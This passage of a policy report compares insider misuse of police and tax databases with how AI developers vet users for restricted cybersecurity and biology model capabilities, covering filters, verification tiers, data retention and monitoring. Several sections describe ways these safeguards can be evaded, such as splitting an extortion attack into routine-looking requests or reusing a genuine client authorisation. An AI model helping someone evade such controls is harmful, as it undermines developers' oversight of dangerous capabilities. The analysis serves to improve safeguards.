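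That same year, Idaho had passed a law that limits police use of plate readers to investigating crimes and traffic accidents and finding missing or endangered people, and bans personal use. But according to the Idaho Legislature's *Automated license plate readers*, those who break the ban face discipline, administrative penalties and "criminal prosecution, if applicable". The words "if applicable" mean that prosecutors have to find an offense in some other law. An obvious candidate is Idaho's computer crime law, which, according to FindLaw's *Computer crime*, punishes knowingly using a computer "without authorization". A sheriff with a valid login could argue that he had authorization, just as Van Buren did.

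The Idaho attorney general's office told the county in February 2026 that it could not prove a crime beyond a reasonable doubt. Its letter mentioned about 152 searches in one month and the sheriff's explanation for them. The attorney general, Raúl Labrador, later told The Washington Post that misuse of license plate readers was not a "standalone crime" in the state, and that he was working with legislators to close this "gap in the law".

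A new offense might not have been enough to convict the sheriff, because prosecutors would have had to show that he was lying about the tests, though a jury might well have disbelieved him, given 700 searches for one car. The IRS avoids this problem by forbidding employees to open a spouse's file for any reason. If Idaho adopted the same rule for plate readers and attached a penalty to it, claiming that the searches were tests would be no defense.

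The sheriff retired in April 2026, about halfway through his term. The most immediate consequence came in February, when police in neighboring Twin Falls, who shared their cameras with his department, cut off the whole department's access. They restored it 48 hours later, after the department had removed the sheriff from the system, adopted a policy and handed over its last two audits. Other western states are considering tighter rules. Utah legislators were preparing a bill in September (Cabrera, *Utah lawmakers are eyeing new Flock camera regulations amid misuse controversies*), and a Wyoming committee is sponsoring one (Hall, 2026, *Lawmakers aim to protect privacy, limit license plate readers like Flock cameras*).

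### Terms of service

The Supreme Court's footnote about contracts and policies also matters to companies whose customers agree to terms of service. Ohm expects courts to find very few crimes based on breaches of those terms. In the cases brought so far, the terms restricted how or why people used a service, for example by banning automated copying, and Van Buren ruled out criminal liability for breaking restrictions of that kind. He also doubts that a judge would treat a clause buried in paragraph 17 of a document nobody reads as a closed gate.

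Wording database rules more carefully is unlikely to change this. The government suggested that a rule against using a database for non-police purposes might count as a limit on access, even if a rule against using information from the database for those purposes did not. According to EFF, the Court refused to let criminal liability depend on that difference in wording.

A direct message to one person may be different. Ohm thinks a letter ordering a particular user to stay away could close the gate, though he admits many other experts disagree. LinkedIn wrote hiQ Labs such a letter because the company was copying LinkedIn members' profiles, and the Supreme Court sent their dispute back to a lower court after Van Buren.

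Customers who have a valid account but break an AI developer's usage terms are also violating restrictions on use, the kind at issue in Van Buren.

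## Why vetting did not prevent the misuse

Prosecutors get involved only after someone has misused a system. Agencies rely first on vetting to prevent misuse, and everyone in the table below had passed their employer's vetting. These cases are among the best documented, so the table cannot show how common each kind of misuse is.

| Who, and which system | Vetting | Kind of misuse | Motive | How it came to light | Sanction |
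|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police chief in Braselton, plate readers | Police hiring, 20 years' service | Personal (alleged) | Former girlfriend | His own text message, then published logs | Arrest; he died before trial |
| Patrol officer in Shively, plate readers | Police hiring | Personal (alleged) | Child's mother | Flock's automated audit | Charges pending |
| 88 police employees in Minnesota, driver website | Police hiring | Personal, at least in part | Interest in friends, relatives and co-workers | State investigations | State suspended 28 and sent 44 a letter; employers fired two |
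| Van Buren, Georgia plate database | Police hiring, training | Sale of a search | Money | Police sting | 18-month sentence; Supreme Court sided with him |
| FBI staff, foreign intelligence data | Top Secret clearance, polygraph | Over-broad official | Their work | Justice Department reviews | No escalating penalties until 2023 |
| Detective in Cottonwood Heights, prescriptions | Police hiring | Over-broad official | Finding a morphine thief | Prosecutions that followed | None; lawsuits failed |
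| Detective in Vernal, prescriptions | Police hiring | Personal | Painkillers | Victims' hidden camera | 18 months' probation |
| Czubinski, tax returns | IRS hiring | Personal | Curiosity about acquaintances and opponents | Search log | Appeals court overturned convictions |
| Littlejohn, tax data | Contractor checks | Disclosure | Politics | News articles | Five years in prison |
| Staff in Nottingham, hospital records | Hospital hiring, yearly training | Personal | Apparently curiosity | A lawyer's question, then the log | About 15 dismissals by October 2026 |

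### Motives that arise after the check

A background check covers the past, but several of these people had no motive for misuse until long after they were checked. The Braselton chief had worked in law enforcement for nearly two decades when his relationship ended. The Nottingham staff had no reason to look for the victims' files until the attacks.

Research on spies supports this explanation. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) studied 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offenses. At least 138, about two-thirds, held a security clearance when they began. In the six months before they started, 68 reportedly had trouble with debt, 20 had marital problems and 19 separated or divorced. Herbig writes that a personal crisis typically builds over months until a smaller event, such as another bill from a divorce lawyer, pushes the person to act.

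These figures come mostly from published accounts with many gaps. Many cleared employees go into debt or get divorced and never spy, so without a comparison group the figures do not show how much a crisis raises the risk.

Some spies had a motive before they were hired. Ana Montes traveled to Cuba for intelligence training in 1985 and practiced taking polygraph tests there. She later became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba, and she reported to the Cubans for 17 years. The people who vetted her could have found her motive but missed it.

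The obvious remedy for motives that develop after vetting is to repeat the checks. *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening to Prevent Insider Attacks* (Baweja, McGrath and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the research for the US Defense Department and drew on interviews with nine specialists in psychological testing. It concluded that testing people only when they apply is insufficient, because a person's risk changes over time. The Department of Energy already requires yearly psychological examinations for people who work with or guard nuclear material.

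Even a yearly examination could miss a case like Shively's, where all the alleged searches took place between January and May. Repeating the criminal record check would be even less useful, because it would not reveal a breakup.

### Why someone searches

Many of the FBI staff who ran improper searches misunderstood the legal standard, and the Cottonwood Heights detective was trying to solve a real crime, so motives that developed after vetting do not explain these searches. Vetting can confirm a person's identity and find reasons in their record to refuse them, but it cannot show that each later search will have a proper purpose.

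A login usually gives access to far more records than any one task requires, so the purpose of each search matters a great deal. Fradella (2026), in *The Trouble with Flock Cameras is the Surveillance System's Architecture*, blames the system's design as well as some of its users.

Broad access explains the scale of the harm well, as when Littlejohn took the records of thousands of people. It explains less well who causes the harm, because most people with the same access apparently do nothing wrong. Narrower rules may help even when staff keep broad access. The IRS bans its staff from looking up relatives and acquaintances, which may be one reason its confirmed violations are rarer than Minnesota's.

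Requiring a stated reason is supposed to limit broad access, but the reason is written by the person it should restrain. The plate-reader system accepted whatever the officers in Shively and Menasha and the sheriff in Idaho entered. The requirement is more useful with people who want to follow the rules, because an FBI agent who has to write down the facts that justify a search may realize there aren't any.

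This explanation does not cover every case. The Nottingham staff did not have to give a reason before opening a file, and giving an honest reason would not have narrowed the Cottonwood Heights search.

### Colleagues who notice and supervisors who audit

Colleagues are often the first to know that something is wrong. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built a model of insider risk from past cases and found that in many of these crimes, managers and co-workers had seen signs of stress or disgruntlement but had not raised an alarm. According to *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, most failures to prevent or detect insider incidents come from human behavior, such as delays in reporting a co-worker, rather than weak technology. Some of these signs are probably clear only in hindsight, because many employees show signs of stress and few of them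 commit crimes.

Herbig describes a 1994 poll in which Americans split evenly on whether someone who sees a person break security rules should report it immediately or first advise the person to stop. The officer in Orange City, Florida, who told a colleague to stop tracking his ex-girlfriend took the second approach.

People with security clearances must report such behavior, but Herbig found that they very rarely do. In later research, focus groups said they would report something clearly linked to security, such as a colleague keeping classified papers at home, but they saw the link less clearly with drinking or marital problems. Yet many of the plate-reader cases involved a troubled relationship, which co-workers are well placed to notice.

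Formal audits have a similar weakness when the auditors work for the person they are auditing. Of 197 plate-reader incidents in one version of the Institute for Justice database, at least 15 involved someone with the rank of sergeant or above, including police chiefs and a sheriff. Subordinates sometimes report their superiors, as the chief deputy in Idaho did. But *Washington Post Investigation Finds Police Misuse of Flock License Plate Camera Network* (2026) reports that many departments had not done even basic oversight, and that two officers faced discipline only because of the Post's reporting.

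Outsiders found much of the misuse in the table. A review of searches first revealed the misuse in at most four of the ten cases, and in the FBI's case the reviewers were lawyers from outside the bureau. The Minnesota auditor's argument for relying on police chiefs is a good reason to ask the chief to explain a suspicious search, but it gives little support for letting the chief decide which searches anyone reviews.

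### Certainty and severity of punishment

*Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), from the US Justice Department's research agency, NIJ, summarizes a review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin. It calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment" and reports no evidence that deterrence increases when conviction or imprisonment becomes more likely.

If that holds for browsing, the near absence of IRS prosecutions matters less than it seems. The IRS dismissed or suspended about 75 percent of its confirmed violators. If it catches one violator in ten, a violator's chance of being dismissed or suspended is 10 percent × 75 percent, or 7.5 percent. Dismissing or suspending every confirmed violator would raise this to 10 percent, while catching two in ten would raise it to 15 percent.

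The hospital email trial fits this account, because the emails carried no penalty and still stopped nearly all repeat viewing.

Evidence from workplaces is less one-sided. *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research* (Trang and Brendel, 2019) combined 35 studies of whether employees follow security rules. It measured how closely compliance tracked the consequences employees expected for breaking the rules, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect relationship).

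| What employees expected | Correlation with compliance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Certain formal punishment | 0.33 | 0.28 to 0.39 |
| Severe formal punishment | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 |
| Swift punishment | 0.22 | 0.13 to 0.31 |

The intervals for certainty and severity overlap, so these studies do not clearly favor either. Both effects are modest, since a correlation of 0.33 accounts for about 11 percent of the variation in compliance. The correlation with severity was 0.40 for malicious or partly malicious behavior and 0.24 for other behavior. The studies relied largely on employees' own accounts of their conduct or on hypothetical scenarios, so they are weaker evidence about what people do when tempted. Still, deliberate misuse such as stalking belongs in the malicious group, so agencies would be unwise to ignore severity when dealing with it.

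Penalties for similar conduct vary widely. An officer in Deer Park, Texas, who allegedly searched for one plate 165 times got a ten-day suspension and a transfer to patrol. The officer indicted in Lufkin, also in Texas, faces felony charges, though he allegedly searched far more often.

Deterrence cannot work on people who believe their search is proper, as most people in the FBI's cases did. It may also fail with someone going through a breakup. The Shively officer's alleged searches after a court order are only weak evidence of this, because about three months had passed without anyone stopping him and he had reason to think nobody was checking.

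### What a stricter screen would do

Agencies could also make vetting stricter. According to Baweja and colleagues, many state and local police agencies already give every applicant psychological tests and a clinical interview. Going further is difficult because misusers are such a small share of users that even a fairly accurate screen would flag mostly innocent people.

Suppose 0.1 percent of Flock's 140,000 users, or 140 people, will misuse their access, and a screen catches half of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else.

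1. The screen catches 70 future misusers and lets the other 70 through.
2. It also flags 1 percent of the remaining 139,860 users, which is about 1,399 innocent people.
3. Of the 1,469 people flagged, 70 are true cases, or 4.8 percent.

An agency that refused everyone the screen flagged would turn away about 20 innocent people for each misuser.

A real screen would probably do worse. Baweja and colleagues cite research that 24 to 50 percent of job applicants deliberately distort their answers to look like good candidates. Traits such as narcissism are somewhat associated with insider attacks, but most people with them never carry one out. Much of the evidence comes from studying offenders after they were caught. Criminologists have had similar trouble. NIJ reports that 2 to 5 percent of offenders commit at least half of all crimes, but that attempts to identify them in advance have failed.

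A flag could lead to further assessment instead of a refusal. The Federal Aviation Administration gives every air traffic controller candidate a personality test, and candidates whose scores cross certain thresholds are assessed further, which may include a clinical interview. One security interview that Baweja and colleagues describe takes three to three and a half hours per person, including scoring. Interviewing all 140,000 Flock users would take at least 420,000 hours, compared with about 4,400 to 5,100 hours for only the 1,469 who were flagged.

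If the interview were as accurate as the first screen and made unrelated mistakes, it would flag 35 of the 70 misusers and about 14 of the 1,399 innocent people whom the screen had flagged. About 71 percent of the people flagged twice would be misusers, but the two stages together would catch only a quarter of all 140 misusers. Assuming unrelated mistakes is also optimistic, since an applicant who lies on the test may also lie in the interview.

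Baweja and colleagues warn that stricter screening can also hurt morale and recruitment, and that the stigma may discourage people from seeking mental health treatment. They recommend that the Defense Department extend psychological screening only to the highest-risk positions.

### How much misuse stays hidden

The share of users who will misuse the system may be far higher than the assumed 0.1 percent. If agencies discover one misuser in ten, the 50 officers in The Washington Post's first count mean there were really 500, or 1 in 280 Flock users instead of 1 in 2,800.

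The newspaper's count had doubled by late September 2026, to at least 100 police department employees charged or accused, according to Slashdot's *Five Police Officers Criminally Charged for Misusing Flock Cameras in Indianapolis* (2026). That is 1 in 1,400 users. If agencies discover only one misuser in ten, the actual rate is 1 in 140.

Probably few of the 50 or more additional people began misusing the system in the seven weeks between the two counts. If most of them had already misused it by early August, no more than about half of the misusers had been detected by then. The share may have been much lower, because the later count is also incomplete.

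These rates are approximate because the known cases span several years, during which more than 140,000 people may have held a login, and because a few of the cases involved other companies' systems.

More hidden misuse would mean existing vetting works less well than the known cases suggest, but it would also strengthen the case for screening. If 1 in 140 users misused the system, there would be 1,000 misusers. The same screen would catch 500 of them and wrongly flag 1,390 other users, so about 26 percent of those flagged would be misusers, instead of 4.8 percent.

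### The case that vetting works unseen

Everyone in the table passed vetting, but that does not show that vetting fails, because nobody observes what rejected applicants would have done. Suppose that 1,000 applicants would have misused a system and vetting turned away 900 of them. A table of the other 100 people's cases would look much like the one above.

The low known rates of misuse, such as the IRS's, fit this view. The 138 spies with clearances that Herbig counted were spread over 69 years, an average of two a year, though the count includes only those who became publicly known. Vetting may also discourage people with something to hide from applying. And it establishes who holds each login, which makes the search log more useful as evidence.

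Baweja and colleagues report that scores on a standard psychopathy checklist predict violence better than criminal history does. This is a reason to think that screening keeps out some dangerous people, even if it seldom identifies future snoopers.

But low known rates of misuse have other possible causes. Most people may be honest whether or not anyone vets them, monitoring may deter the rest, and much misuse may go undiscovered. Over-broad searches at the FBI fell steeply after changes unrelated to hiring, which suggests that vetting has little effect on them. This is much weaker evidence about people who sell records or spy, and vetting has a better chance of stopping them.

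### Evidence that could separate the two views

The best test would compare people who passed and failed the same vetting while both groups had access. The IRS already comes close to creating these groups, because its full background investigations start only after hiring. A study could compare the searches of employees who later failed the investigation with those of employees who passed. If those who failed had misused their access far more often, that would be good evidence that vetting keeps out misusers. Similar rates would suggest that vetting does little to prevent this kind of misuse.

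Another comparison is possible in borderline cases, such as when the FBI's rules let officials decide whether to accept an applicant with a misdemeanor conviction. If one agency accepts applicants whom another would refuse, their later conduct shows how such people behave once they have a login. However, the accepted applicants may pose less risk than those refused, since an official chose to accept them.

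An agency could test whether the benefit of vetting wears off by rechecking staff on randomly chosen dates and seeing whether misuse is lower in the months after a check than in the months before. The closest evidence is GAO's finding that newer IRS employees committed fewer than their share of violations, but supervisors may watch new staff more closely, which could also explain the difference.

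All of these comparisons need a random sample of searches that someone outside the agency reviews. Otherwise, a higher rate in one group may only mean that its members were watched more closely. The comparisons also need many people, because at the IRS's confirmed rate, a group of 19,000 employees would produce only about ten violations in a year. Only a large agency, or several working together, could learn much from such comparisons.

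## How AI developers vet users for restricted capabilities

Police departments and the IRS vet their own employees, but an AI developer that restricts a capability has to vet strangers, most of whom work for someone else, and do it quickly enough that they bother to apply. Anthropic and OpenAI both run vetting programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic's cybersecurity programs began only in April 2026, and their rules have changed several times since.

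### The same help for defenders and attackers

A vulnerability is a software mistake that an attacker can use, and an exploit is code that uses it. A company's security team looks for vulnerabilities and often writes an exploit to prove that one is real before asking engineers to fix it. A criminal takes the same steps to break in. A developer therefore can't tell much about what a person will do next from a request for help with either step. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls cybersecurity "inherently dual use" for this reason. Biology has a similar problem, since knowledge of how a virus escapes the immune system can help someone design a vaccine or a more dangerous virus.

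Developers limit which capabilities the public can use. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent some high-risk questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, who heads product management for research at the company, acknowledged that this would also divert some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

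Later filters are more precise. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the model's cybersecurity filters interrupt users of its coding tool about 60 percent less often than the earlier ones did, partly because Anthropic now lets the public use the model to find vulnerabilities. Requests to write exploits or attack a system to test it still go to a different model. The biology filters react 85 percent less often to harmless elementary and medical questions, but questions about research and development still go to a different model.

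Vetting determines which safeguards apply to a user. Anthropic's two most capable products, Fable and Mythos, are the same model with different safeguards, and only vetted users can have Mythos. For most people the difference is small. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervened. A penetration tester, who attacks systems with the owner's permission to find their weaknesses, has much more reason to apply, because Fable's safeguards block the main part of the job.

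Restricting only the strongest model would not be enough. With its safeguards removed, Opus 5.5, which anyone can buy, scored 67.6 percent on a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 61.7 percent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic therefore also filters its less expensive models, Opus and Sonnet, for the public, and vetted users apply to have those filters relaxed.

### From Project Glasswing to open applications

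In early April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations through Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to the public. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected similar capabilities to soon reach people who would not use them safely, and it wanted defenders to repair important software first.

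By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities rated high or critical, about 200 each. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) then announced about 150 more members from more than fifteen countries. The new members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

US export controls made the next model, Mythos 5, unavailable for some weeks after its release in June. ERP Today's *life sciences AI* linked the ban to cybersecurity concerns and reported that even after the government lifted the ban, only approved US organizations could use the model.

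In August, Anthropic found a way to spread the model's benefits while vetting fewer people. According to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the company built the model into Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs for a person to review. Customers get the model's help with this one defensive task, but not free use of the model.

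On October 6, Anthropic reorganized its Cyber Verification Program, a separate scheme for security professionals, into three levels of access and added the Mythos models. Members of Project Glasswing were to move to the highest level. At the end of November, verified security teams in the US public sector got Mythos 5.2 through Amazon's cloud service for government work, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

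### What Anthropic checks

The table shows the three levels as of December 2026, according to Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program*. A red team imitates an attacker to test an organization's defenses.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
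| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Users per organization | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Organization must attest to background checks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; reviewed with the US government |

The check for Defense Access is light. An individual shows a passport or similar photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, describes their security work and accepts the terms. An organization also supplies its legal name, address and registration number, and attests to some basic security measures. The list of things to prepare does not include a criminal record check or proof of experience. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whose work Anthropic's filters blocked one morning and whose application Anthropic approved that afternoon.

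A light check still has some value, because it ties an account to a real person whom Anthropic can ban. It also makes it harder to open accounts in bulk. Anthropic says that some people use thousands of fake accounts to copy its models.

Red Team Access requires evidence of professional work. A penetration testing firm needs one piece of evidence in its own name, such as an accreditation, membership in an international forum of incident response teams, or recent credit for reporting a vulnerability to the public CVE catalog. A firm without this must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two testers with recognized certificates, and document recent work.

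A company's own red team must supply proof of the company's security program, the name of its leader, and evidence of the team's skill. Both company and government teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. Teams confirm this rule about authorized purpose when they apply, and the help page lists no requirement to provide a case code or a client's permission before each job.

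Anthropic leaves much of the vetting of individuals to their employers. An administrator chooses which employees get access and can add more without a new application. For the two higher access levels, those employees must belong to the team named in the original application. Anthropic relies on the organization's own statement that it runs background checks. On the Team plan, which is for smaller organizations, every user gets Defense Access whether or not they do security work.

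Anthropic enforces some rules automatically. If an organization using its developer console exceeds the limit on users, all of its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will also require logins that resist phishing and will stop allowing the long-lived digital keys that programs use to log in. These measures make stolen or borrowed access less likely, but they don't prevent people from misusing their own access.

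### What stays blocked, and what Anthropic keeps

No level permits extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage or the mass destruction of data. Anthropic also bans any request "with stated malicious intent", a rule that will mainly catch people who reveal their intent. The program relaxes only the cybersecurity filters, so a vetted penetration tester gets no extra help with biology. Anthropic warns that some permitted work will still be refused while it improves the filters.

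Approval covers work on the organization's own systems and independent bug hunting. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs further approval for each service, and its own staff must operate the model and review the results before the client sees them. Since October, Anthropic has also accepted applications for products built on the model, but only if customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet allow products that let customers prompt the model. Without these rules, one approved firm could pass the capability on to thousands of unvetted people.

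Participants must normally let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse. For Mythos models, the standard period is 30 days. Automated systems flag suspicious activity, and people review the flags. The program is largely unavailable on Amazon Bedrock because Bedrock does not yet support this human review.

An organization that already has an exemption from data retention for Fable or Mythos can use the program internally with none of its data retained. If Anthropic later becomes suspicious of a user there, it will have no old conversations to review. Anthropic's planned replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, will store the data in infrastructure that the customer controls. Automated monitoring will continue, but by default the customer will do any human review, so a company will judge its own staff, as police departments do.

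Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies. It can also remove users who serve customers without approval. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. The help page has no information on appeals or on whether Anthropic would report a user to the police or their employer. It also has no figures for refusals or removals, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate of misuse per user.

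The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists several reasons for refusal, including work that is not mainly defensive and an identity that Anthropic cannot confirm. Anthropic also considers whether the capability could be diverted and whether someone, such as a government, could compel the organization to provide access. It is more cautious about organizations that primarily serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass on the capability or use it for something else. Government red teams can still apply.

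### Biologists and OpenAI's defenders

The developers publish much less about how they vet biologists. Anthropic created its Life Sciences Verification Program in partnership with the US government, and life sciences researchers can now apply to it for Mythos 5.2. Accepted researchers get filters designed for professional research, and all the other filters remain. In its announcements about the two latest Mythos models, Anthropic does not explain what evidence a scientist needs or how access ends.

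Biologists have good reason to want access. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that attach to a chosen target, which is how many medicines work, and two outside organizations tested the designs. Nearly half worked, compared with the 10 to 15 percent typical in the field. Anthropic also tested whether the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, partly through an exercise in which PhD-level biologists worked alongside AI experts. It concluded that the model was more capable than Mythos 5 but below the next level of risk in its safety policy, and kept the restrictions.

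OpenAI's equivalent is open to fewer people. In July 2026, its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* was for "select institutions" that already had service agreements with the company, and they applied through their account representatives. OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety and security controls and its intended work. Approved users get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but the models still refuse anything associated with weapons. OpenAI says it monitors closely for abuse. Its help page does not give the minimum standards, how long OpenAI keeps data, how many institutions have access, or how OpenAI withdraws access.

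OpenAI has a cybersecurity program called Trusted Access for Cyber. AppSec Santa reports that on April 30, 2026, OpenAI used it to restrict the model GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders. TechCrunch pointed out that OpenAI had recently criticized Anthropic for limiting Mythos. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu, who had enrolled in both companies' cybersecurity programs, found them similar. That is one applicant's impression, and applicants see only the questions, not how the companies weigh the answers.

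### Defenders charged with ransomware attacks

In late 2025, US prosecutors charged people who worked in incident response and ransomware negotiation with carrying out ransomware attacks. Ransomware locks a victim's files so the attacker can demand payment to unlock them. Incident responders investigate and contain such attacks, and negotiators bargain with the attackers on the victim's behalf.

Vetted-access programs are meant to admit people such as incident responders. Anthropic lists incident response among the uses for Defense Access, and an incident responder could apply with their real name, a real employer and a truthful description of their work. The identity check would give no reason to reject them, though it would still help investigators if they later misused their access.

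Anthropic's ban on extortion would stop only part of an extortion attack. Someone planning one might ask the model how a piece of malware works and then whether a certain vulnerability is real, which incident responders also routinely ask. The request most obviously related to extortion is for the ransom note, which an attacker can write without an advanced model.

The rule about clients may be more useful. Someone approved only for internal work who probes another company's network has broken a condition of access, and a reviewer can notice that without guessing their motive. Bug hunters complicate this, because they may legitimately examine other companies' products. So do incident responders whose firm has approval to serve clients, since they routinely work on unfamiliar networks. To tell them from an attacker, a reviewer would need to know which clients had hired the firm.

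### The case for giving defenders more

Policy researchers use the term "differential access" for deliberately giving defenders better AI tools than attackers can get, or giving them the tools earlier. An attacker needs to find only one vulnerability that the defenders have missed, while the defenders need time to find and repair as many as they can and distribute the fixes. A head start therefore helps defenders even if attackers eventually get equally good tools.

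Project Glasswing gave its first members a head start of about five months, counting only Anthropic's models. They began using Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities in early April, and the public could do the same with Fable 5.1 in September. The advantage could have been shorter if attackers had other tools in the meantime.

Managed access is a similar proposal for biological AI tools, under which developers would check users more strictly for more dangerous tools. The argument about a head start is weaker in biology because a vaccine takes months or years to develop and then has to reach people, while a software company can send out a fix within days. Restrictions in biology therefore have to keep dangerous help away from attackers for much longer.

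Vetting also cannot cover every tool. Mythos 5.1 designed its proteins with open-source tools, and Anthropic had it speed up seven other open-source biology models by up to 2.5 times. Anyone can download such models, and their developers cannot later revoke access from a user they no longer trust. Developers would have to restrict access before release, but many of these tools come from academic groups with no staff to check applicants.

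### Fairness, privacy and exclusion

Some objections concern power. The Axios headline called Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" because their decisions determine which defenders get the best tools. A security company without access may lose business to one that has it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest because it sells Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2, while other companies cannot yet sell products that let customers prompt the model. That rule has a good safety reason, but outsiders cannot check that Anthropic applies it for that reason alone. Published criteria help, and the October changes improved on Project Glasswing, whose members Anthropic had chosen itself.

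Privacy is a concern because vetted users accept closer scrutiny than the public. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the program as giving security specialists models without filters in return for more surveillance. Some filters remain, but the surveillance is real. A penetration tester's conversations with the model may describe weaknesses a client has not yet fixed, so a 30-day archive of them would be valuable to a thief. Keeping the archive on the customer's own systems reduces this risk for Anthropic's customers but also removes the independent human review.

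Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* raises the possibility that the government could see the data, noting that the 30-day period matches one in a White House order on AI. But that order set up a voluntary framework for companies to share new models with the government before release. Sharing a model does not reveal customers' conversations, so the matching periods are weak evidence that the government could see the data.

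The rules also favor established organizations. Independent researchers, however good their record, can get only Defense Access, and only on a paid plan, so they cannot do the exploit development that the program allows at Red Team level. A one-person consultancy cannot qualify as a small testing firm, because that route requires two certified testers, but it could qualify with an accreditation or a recent CVE credit in the firm's name. Individuals are harder to hold to account than companies, which have contracts and reputations to lose. But an independent researcher with ten years of published discoveries is arguably safer to approve than a new employee whom an administrator has just added.

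Foreign researchers face further obstacles. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, only certain US organizations could use it, even though Project Glasswing had earlier included members in more than fifteen countries. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to admit more organizations at home and abroad. Under the December rules, Defense Access has no nationality requirement and applicants can use any national identity card. A British accreditation can support an application for Red Team Access. The US government is still involved in every decision on Specialized Access, so a foreign company that tests its own country's power grid needs a US review to get it.

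## What the record cases imply for vetting AI users

Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told Rankin and Lauer that anyone with policing experience could have foreseen officers running "curiosity searches" on license plate readers, because older police databases had the same problem. AI developers have a similar warning in the record cases. Everyone in those cases had passed vetting, so most of the useful lessons concern what happens after someone gets a login. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* likewise describes its checks on identity and professional use as reducing misuse without preventing all of it.

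### Checking the purpose against someone else's record

The IRS can compare a search with work-assignment records that the employee did not create. A reason the searcher types in is much weaker evidence, since officers have entered "hehehe" as a reason.

For a penetration tester, the equivalent is the client's written permission, which normally lists the systems the tester may attack and the dates. A developer could ask for that list and flag any request that targets a system not on it. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published rules require this for each job. Users of Daybreak, as OpenAI now calls its cybersecurity program, must own the systems they test or have explicit authorization, but OpenAI relies on them to comply.

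Such a check works only if somebody compares the document with the work. EFF has pointed out that an officer can reuse a genuine case number, and a tester with a real contract at one bank could likewise attach it to an attack on another. Some honest work, such as hunting for bugs in widely used software, has no client. Clients may also not want an AI company to hold a list of their weakest systems, although the tester's employer could keep the list and produce it only when a reviewer asks.

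### Approval before the riskiest uses

The best evidence for prior approval comes from the FBI's batch jobs, which rarely broke the rules once a lawyer had to approve each one. The requirement was practical because there were so few batch jobs.

AI developers mostly approve an organization once and then let its staff make as many requests as they like. OpenAI requires a second approval for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized model, even for organizations in Daybreak's higher tier, Daybreak Red, but that approval is still given to a team. A developer copying the FBI's rule would require a second person's consent before the model did something specific and dangerous, such as writing an attack on a power plant's control system.

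An approver who works for the requester may not prevent misuse. The police chief in Creve Coeur, Illinois, allegedly had other officers track his former wife, according to the Institute for Justice. An approver at the AI developer would be more independent but would know little beyond what the requester had written.

The usual objection is delay, which is a serious problem for incident responders, who may already have an attacker inside a client's network. An emergency bypass like the one Flock plans for police could work here, provided people use it far less often than the Norwegian hospital staff used theirs.

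### Who reads the logs

Justice Department lawyers found most of the FBI's violations, whereas in some towns the police chief receives the alerts about his own searches. AI developers start with an advantage in detecting misuse because they are outside their customers' organizations, but they are now giving up part of that advantage.

Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers will review automated flags about their own staff. The systems that raise these flags scan a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen logins or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers had good reasons to want this arrangement, since banks, law firms and drug companies hold material that the law forbids outsiders to read, and their own staff know which projects are real.

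OpenAI is testing a similar system called Private Safety Processing. Its staff cannot read a customer's content even after the system flags it, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). But OpenAI receives the type and severity of each alert and can act on them. This improves on review by the customer alone, because if a customer took no action after five serious alerts about the same user, someone outside the company could ask why.

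The arrangement matters most at small security firms, where the person who reviews the alerts may be the person who caused them. OpenAI's contract gives customers a financial reason to be careful, since it lifts the usual limits on their liability if someone misuses approved credentials. That may encourage a firm to watch its staff closely, but it may also discourage the firm from reporting any misuse it finds.

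### Suspending access and ending it

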